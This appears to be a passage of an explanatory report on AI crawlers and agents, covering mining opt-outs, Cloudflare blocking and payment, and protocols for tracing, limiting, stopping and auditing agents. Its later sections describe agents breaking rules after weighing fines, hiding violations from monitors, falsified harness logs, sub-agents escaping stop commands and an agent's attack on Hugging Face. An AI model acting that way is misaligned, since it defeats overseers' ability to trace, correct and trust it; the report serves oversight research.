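The date in the last row matters because the appeal court judged machine-readability by the technology available at the time of the copying. Keller doubts that a court would decide the same way about a download in 2025, since language models can now read terms of service. But in the scraping test by Imperial and colleagues, some agents opened a site's terms and wrongly concluded that scraping was allowed. A court that accepted prose as machine-readable would also have to decide how reliably software must understand it.

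Keller, who co-edits the AIPREF vocabulary and so has a stake in this, argues that reservations need shared terms. The stock agency's ban never mentioned data mining, so software would have had to infer that it covered mining. The ticket site would avoid this problem with `tdm-reservation: 1`, which explicitly reserves all mining. A line such as `train-ai=n` is just as easy to parse, but it refuses only the training of generative models, not other kinds of mining.

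Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It may not end the case, because the judges may first have to refer questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice.

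### The Code of Practice and the list of signals

AI companies can also face fines in the EU without being sued. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4(3) reservations. Developers that break their duties under the Act risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet this requirement. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, as defined in RFC 9309. They also commit to following other suitable machine-readable protocols, such as metadata in a file, that are either recognised standards or both technically workable and widely used by rightholders.

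The robots.txt commitment in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets regulators ask whether a company follows the file, but it has large gaps. It covers crawlers that gather training data, whether the company or a contractor runs them. It doesn't clearly cover fetchers that load a page to answer one person's question, or ready-made datasets that a company buys. Signing the code is also voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though both still have to comply with the AI Act.

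"Widely used" is hard to apply when owners can choose from TDMRep, RSL, Cloudflare's Content Signals, C2PA and several other schemes. The European Commission therefore opened a consultation in December 2025 to draw up a list of generally agreed protocols that model developers should follow. With a list, owners would know which signal to publish, and companies could no longer claim not to know about it. The choice of protocols would also matter more. If the Commission listed only a scheme that refuses all mining, for example, owners who object only to generative AI would have to refuse other kinds of mining too.

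### Blocking by purpose

A site can block an operator that ignores its signal, whatever a court would think of the signal. The site's server, or a network in front of it such as Cloudflare's, refuses the request, so the operator doesn't get the page. The network may recognise the software by its name, internet address, behaviour or Web Bot Auth signature. Blocking can also help the owner in court, because a login or similar barrier is much closer than robots.txt to the measures that US law protects.

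In July 2026 Cloudflare divided AI traffic into three categories, so that owners could set a rule for each:

| Category | Purpose | What the ticket site's owner might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding pages and sending people to them | Allow |
| Agent | Acting for a person, for example by comparing fares | Allow on fares pages, block at the checkout |
| Training | Collecting material to train models | Block |

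Since 15 September, Cloudflare has blocked agents from pages with advertisements on domains that join its service, unless the owner changes the setting. This makes sense because agents don't look at the ads that pay for a page. But as with its other defaults, Cloudflare is in effect deciding for owners who never open the settings.

The categories work best when each program has a single purpose. Google's ordinary crawlers also fetch the pages it uses for AI, so an owner can't block one kind of fetching without the other. Likewise, a site that allows search crawlers would let in a company that fetches pages for search and later trains on them.

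### From paying for fetches to paying for answers

An owner can also charge a crawler instead of refusing it. In July 2025 Cloudflare introduced *pay per crawl*, which uses code 402 much as x402 does. The crawler receives a price and, if its operator agrees to pay, repeats the request with a header accepting it. Cloudflare then delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the owner.

The weakness is that a fetch says little about how much a page is worth to the AI company. As Chen and colleagues found, AI services answer new questions from copies they have already fetched. Publishers have therefore become more interested in charging each time a page contributes to an answer, which RSL already lets them request. Suppose the ticket site charges either 1 cent per fetch or 0.1 cents per answer:

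| What happens to the page | Paid per fetch | Paid per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched once, used in 500 answers | 1 cent | 50 cents |
| Fetched five times, never used | 5 cents | Nothing |
| Fetched once, used only for training | 1 cent | Nothing |

Payment per answer is fairer to the owner of a popular page, and it doesn't charge an operator for pages that turn out to be useless. However, the owner has to rely on the AI company's count of answers. A large publisher might negotiate a right to audit that count, but a small one probably couldn't. Training would need a separate price.

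Either price works only if the owner can refuse those who don't pay, including crawlers that pose as browsers.

### Does blocking cost publishers readers?

Blocking AI crawlers may also hurt a site. Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers University and Ron Berman of the Wharton School found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic. The study therefore measures the effect of a signal that many operators obey, not of a firewall.

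Zhao and Berman used *difference-in-differences*. They compared the change in traffic at publishers that blocked AI crawlers with the change over the same period at publishers that didn't. If weekly visits to one newspaper fall by 12% after it blocks the crawlers, while visits to similar newspapers without a block fall by 5%, the method attributes the difference of 7 percentage points to the block. This removes the effect of anything that affects all publishers equally, such as a quiet month for news or the general shift of readers to chatbots.

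Comparing publishers that blocked with those that didn't can't separate the effect of blocking from other causes that affect only the blockers. Publishers chose whether and when to block, and one that blocked may have put up a paywall or cut its staff in the same month. A publisher that was already losing readers to AI might also have been quicker to block. Similar trends in the two groups before the block would make the comparison more convincing, but they wouldn't rule out a change that came at the same time as the block. A stronger test would randomly choose which sites, or sections of a site, block first.

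Some traffic figures also include bots, so a site that turns bots away will appear to lose visitors even if every human reader stays. The December 2025 version of the paper addressed this with separate data on people's browsing. It estimated that large publishers lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their visits by people. The loss of human visits suggests that the effect is not just missing bots, but its size is very uncertain because estimates range from 7% to 23%.

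A plausible explanation is that AI services stop linking to publishers they can't read. The result may not apply to the ticket site, whose customers mostly arrive because they need a train. It also covers traffic, not income, so a publisher that blocks crawlers to sell a licence could lose readers and still make more money. Still, a publisher that expects to lose 7% of its visits will hesitate to refuse crawlers, and AI companies know this when they negotiate.

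### Who else gets blocked?

Blocks also stop people the owner didn't mean to exclude. In the September survey of merchants, software that openly identified itself couldn't read some sites, especially travel sites. Some of those owners presumably wanted to keep out scrapers but would have welcomed a customer's agent. Owners rarely hear about such mistakes, because a traveller whose agent can't read the fares will buy elsewhere without complaining.

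In Europe, the directive lets a university mine works for scientific research even if the owner has reserved the right to do so, but a firewall that can't distinguish a university's crawler from a company's will block both. The right to copy is then of little use to the university unless it can persuade each owner, or the network, to let its crawler in. Archives that keep old web pages face the same obstacle.

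Tools for disabled people are harder to classify. A screen reader running in an ordinary browser usually looks like any other visitor. But a blind traveller might prefer an agent that finds the fare, fills in the form and reads out the result, and Cloudflare's system would treat it like any other agent. An exemption for assistive tools would help her, but any scraper could claim it too, so somebody would have to decide which tools qualify.

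That decision would probably fall to the companies that run the blocking systems. Keller warns that without open standards for refusals, European opt-outs could support a new layer of intermediaries that makes paying for each crawl or click normal. Cloudflare already handles the blocking and the payments. A wrongly blocked operator can't switch to another network, because each site's owner chooses the network. It has to persuade Cloudflare to unblock it or ask each owner for an exception.

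These drawbacks are a reason to block narrowly. The ticket site's owner could require a login at the checkout, limit how fast unknown software may search, and leave the fares pages open. That would protect the payments and the servers while letting in researchers and travellers' agents. But anyone could also use the fares to train a model, and the owner would still depend on copyright law to protect those pages.

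## Which oversight tasks can a protocol perform?

Blocking an agent protects only one site, and the agent can try the next, so some researchers want systems that many sites and operators share. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call these systems *agent infrastructure* and compare them to roads. Driver training changes how people drive, while traffic lights and speed cameras affect every driver, including badly trained ones. Similarly, a developer can train a model to follow instructions. The ticket site can't inspect the training of a stranger's agent, but it can check a signature or refuse a payment.

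Speed is another reason. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that an agent can take several consequential steps before any person notices. They propose identifiers for agents, monitoring while agents work, and logs for later investigation.

Later work is more divided about who should build this infrastructure. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects companies to build most of it because customers want agents they can control. But companies have less reason to guard against failures that spread across many firms, since few customers choose an agent for that protection.

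The table divides oversight into five tasks.

| Task | What the protocol must carry | Who must check it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what agents do | A mark that identifies agents, and an identifier shared by all steps of a task | The operator and each service the agent uses | Agents that use ordinary web pages |
| Attribute an action | Links from the action to an agent, and from the agent to a person or company | The service, the model's provider, sometimes a court | Models on private computers, front men |
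| Limit an action beforehand | The limit, who set it and when it expires | Whoever carries out the action | Harmful plans made of permitted steps |
| Stop or reverse an action | Identifiers for the agent and any agents it started, and proof of who may stop them | The operator and services that accept the agent's tokens | Unknown sub-agents, irreversible actions |
| Settle responsibility | Exact records of approvals and actions | An auditor with records from a second party | Logs written only by the party under review |

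### Seeing what agents do

An agent's operator can see everything that goes into and out of the model, while a service receives only the requests sent to it. The ticket site would receive a search and a payment, but no sign that the agent had also read the traveller's email. Monitoring during a task can catch clear violations, such as spending above a cap, without storing anything. Detecting harms that emerge slowly, such as bias in an agent that screens job applicants, requires somebody to keep logs for a long time.

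An agent that opens ordinary web pages and clicks like a person sends none of the protocol's identifiers. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues hoped that many operators would still choose programming interfaces because they are more convenient. The 2025 paper proposes *agent channels*, separate routes for agent traffic that allow more requests than the pages designed for people. It warns that there may be little time to encourage the use of these channels, because agents might soon handle pages designed for people well.

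That has largely happened. Comet and Google-Agent both operate ordinary web pages, and in the survey of merchants, an ordinary browser could open pages that blocked openly automated software. Agent channels now have to compete with ordinary web pages, which already work for agents and attract less scrutiny.

People who run agents on their own computers also avoid monitoring by a provider. Cloud companies could ask customers with very large deployments to show that they monitor their agents, but this wouldn't cover someone running a few agents at home.

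### Attributing an action

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a legal claim needs two links, one from the action to an agent and one from the agent to a legal person. Signatures can provide the first. Without the second, the paper argues, somebody could watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and "still have no defendant".

The evidence is often split between companies. A site has a record of the harm, and the company hosting the model has a record of the customer's account, but neither can match the two alone. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported an attack by an agent using an unknown model. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agent as its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

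Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a faster method:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive code where the agent will read it. Their example is `RMA-7T4Q19` in a customer support message.
2. The agent passes the message to its model, so the code enters the model provider's logs.
3. The authorised body sends the provider the code and a narrow time window.
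4. The provider searches its logs for the code and finds the session and account.

The agent doesn't have to identify itself or use a special protocol, so the method also works on agents that browse ordinary pages. In tests where operators didn't try to evade the method, these codes identified sessions almost perfectly. A dishonest operator could filter out strange codes before they reach the model. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use signals in the meaning of the text, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing these signals would also remove information the agent needs.

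The method fails if the operator runs the model on its own computers, because there is no outside provider to ask. The account holder may also be acting for someone else. He et al. acknowledge that their own system could identify a real person who isn't the one responsible.

Compulsory registration has a similar gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that ties every agent to a legal person. Registered businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but the paper concedes that the registry would not affect what those agents do elsewhere.

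### Limiting an action beforehand

AP2's signed mandates and restricted tokens both let the ticket site check the traveller's 80-euro limit without relying on the agent's model.

A plan can do harm even when every step is within its limit. Suppose the ticket site lets each customer hold four unpaid seats. A ticket reseller's agent starts 50 more agents under separate accounts, and each holds four. The reseller now holds 200 seats, though none of the agents has broken the rule.

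If every request carried the identifier of the agent that started the others, the site could count the 200 seats together. But this would work only if the agents reported the identifier honestly or a platform the reseller doesn't control added it.

Linking steps is harder when they happen on different sites. A scammer's agent might buy a mailing list from one company, send letters through another and collect payments through a third. All three sales could be ordinary. Chan suggests that companies could pool anonymised data on agents' behaviour to spot large-scale failures, much as US financial regulators look for risks across the banking system. The pooled data might reveal a surge in one kind of activity but, being anonymised, would not easily connect three purchases to one scam.

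### Stopping or reversing an action

A stop command has to reach every copy of the agent and everything the agent has started. The 2024 paper says there was no way to tell when an agent had created a sub-agent, so the traveller could stop the first agent while its sub-agent kept searching. Cancelling access is more reliable if services check for cancellation on every call. In the system He and colleagues describe, a cancelled credential stops working at the next call a service verifies.

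Sites can also act together in an emergency. With a separate agent channel, a payment company could block all agents while people continued to pay. Chan compares such measures to the circuit breakers that pause stock trading, which US regulators standardised after the 1987 crash. Blocking agents this way would also stop harmless ones, and it would not stop agents that use the pages meant for people.

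Only some actions can be reversed. The ticket site can refund a ticket, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a passport scan to a stranger. Chan and colleagues also warn of moral hazard: if refunds were always available, users might watch their agents less carefully and leave merchants with the cost. They suggest insurance with a deductible, so that users would still pay part of the cost.

A company can benefit immediately from tools for reviewing and undoing an agent's actions, even if few others adopt them, whereas an identifier is useless until other parties recognise it.

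### Settling responsibility afterwards

Operators often make claims such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains that, for such a claim to be checked, the operator must specify the exact policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, a policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval must name the recipient and the attachment. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

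| Email | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three records agree, and the approval came before sending | Followed the policy |
| Second | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no approval | Broke the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered an email that is missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

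The second email alone disproves the claim that every email had approval. Proving such a claim is much harder, because the auditor must know that no email is missing from the records.

A log that only the agent writes can't show that it includes everything the agent did. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and one unapproved email, but logs only the approved ones. Its log would be identical if it had sent only the approved emails, so an auditor who sees only the log can't tell whether the agent sent the third. A digital signature doesn't help, because it shows only that nobody has changed the log since the agent signed it.

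In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 *harnesses*, the programs that run a model and carry out its actions, and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. When they made one harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply or inventing a sentence, the record's tamper check passed every time.

Careful readers also missed many alterations. In 115 records, each altered in one place, groups of three people deciding by majority noticed 37% of the alterations, and the best AI reader noticed about half with few false alarms. Comparing the harness's record with a separate ledger of messages between the harness and the model worked far better. In one set of tests, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

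The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejected a model's reply without recording the reply or the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Logs can therefore mislead auditors even when nobody is hiding anything.

For a ticket purchase, the ticket site and the bank are natural second sources because both keep records for their own reasons, but AI training has no such source. Delegation causes another gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping records consistent across companies to whoever runs the system coordinating the agents, but in the train example, two companies run the two agents and nobody coordinates both.

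The law will require more logs, though not necessarily independent ones. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for certain listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The article doesn't set out which records would settle a particular claim, and a ticket-buying agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even with a complete record, someone would still have to decide whether the traveller, an operator or the ticket site should pay for a mistake.

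### When does an operator comply?

A simple model helps to show how these tasks affect an operator's choices. The operator complies when

*c* < *b* + *p* × *F*

Here *c* is the annual cost of complying, *b* is the benefit of being admitted to sites, *p* is the chance of being caught breaking the rules, and *F* is the penalty. The benefit *b* includes only what the operator couldn't get by posing as an ordinary browser.

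These numbers are invented. Complying costs an operator 50,000 euros a year. At first, admission is worth 10,000 euros, the chance of being caught is 2%, and the penalty is 500,000 euros.

| Change | *b* | *p* × *F* | Total | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2% × 500,000 = 10,000 | 20,000 | No |
| Identity: sites favour signed agents | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | No |
| Logging: the chance of being caught rises to 6% | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | No |
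| Liability: the penalty rises to 1.5 million | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | No |
| Logging and liability | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| All three | 30,000 | 90,000 | 120,000 | Yes |

Logging and liability each add 20,000 euros alone, but together they add 80,000 because the model multiplies the chance of being caught by the penalty. Identity can also make violators easier to catch, but the table doesn't include this effect.

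The model also shows why a ban on AI training is hard to enforce. If the chance of being caught were 0.1%, and admission were still worth 10,000 euros, the penalty would have to exceed 40 million euros. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar model for data protection, without the benefit of admission. With its illustrative figures, a company complies once the combined chance of a breach and a sanction exceeds 2.9%. The paper concludes that a regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

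The model fits companies fairly well because they have money, can be sued, and want access again next year, but an agent pursuing its own aims doesn't pay fines. In the incidents examined in *Deviant Machines* (2026), the developer, its partner and the victim bore the losses, not the agent. A developer could penalise the agent in training, but *Deviant Machines* warns that this might teach it to hide violations if the penalties depend on the signals monitors use.

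Stating a fine can backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), when a rule came with a penalty, some models compared the expected fine with the extra cost of a certified supplier and chose to break the rule. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models.

Refusing access works regardless of an agent's goals. For example, an agent can't pay at a checkout that rejects its token. Liability can help indirectly by giving the developer a reason to control the agent, but only if the developer can do so.

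### Gatekeepers, privacy and false assurance

Shared infrastructure gives power to whoever runs it. A company that both sells and certifies agents could approve its own more readily than its competitors'. Bad designs can also be hard to replace. Chan and colleagues give the example of the system that directs internet traffic between networks, which lets any network claim to offer a route to another. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that checks these claims.

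Competition between certifiers wouldn't guarantee honest checks. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

Detailed logs reveal information about users as well as agents. If the traveller's agent handles her email, shopping and medical appointments, its log records much of her private life. The 2024 paper recommends giving investigators only the detail they need, and collecting less for low-risk tasks. Monitoring without keeping logs protects privacy better, but it leaves less evidence for a later dispute.

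Under China's planned national identity system for agents, the Ministry of Public Security would know the user's identity, and the State Information Center would know which pseudonym belongs to which agent. Websites would learn neither, and an investigator would need both agencies to identify someone. This would protect users from companies much better than from the state, because a government able to compel both agencies could identify anyone, as He and colleagues accept.

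A permission system may also reassure people too much. The traveller might see an approval button and a signed log and assume that somebody is watching the agent. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that naming a responsible person isn't effective oversight unless that person can see what is happening, has time to act, and has a working stop control. This is a good reason to test the controls but a weak one for omitting them, since an agent without a log or a spending limit is no easier to oversee.

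### What has anyone tested?

There appears to be no published trial showing that shared infrastructure makes agents in everyday use easier to trace, stop or hold to account. Researchers have tested individual parts, such as the tracing codes and the separate ledger, mostly under controlled conditions. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares several existing registries, including MCP's and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, but listing agents is only a first step towards holding anyone responsible for them.

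China's system may provide the first evidence on a national scale. A paper by He and colleagues describes it as built and due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. The paper predates the launch and contains no measurements, but it lists the questions they plan to answer. Audit methods would be easier to test. Zhao and colleagues suggest planting known violations in a set of records, deleting some of the evidence, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including in cases where they should find the evidence inconclusive.
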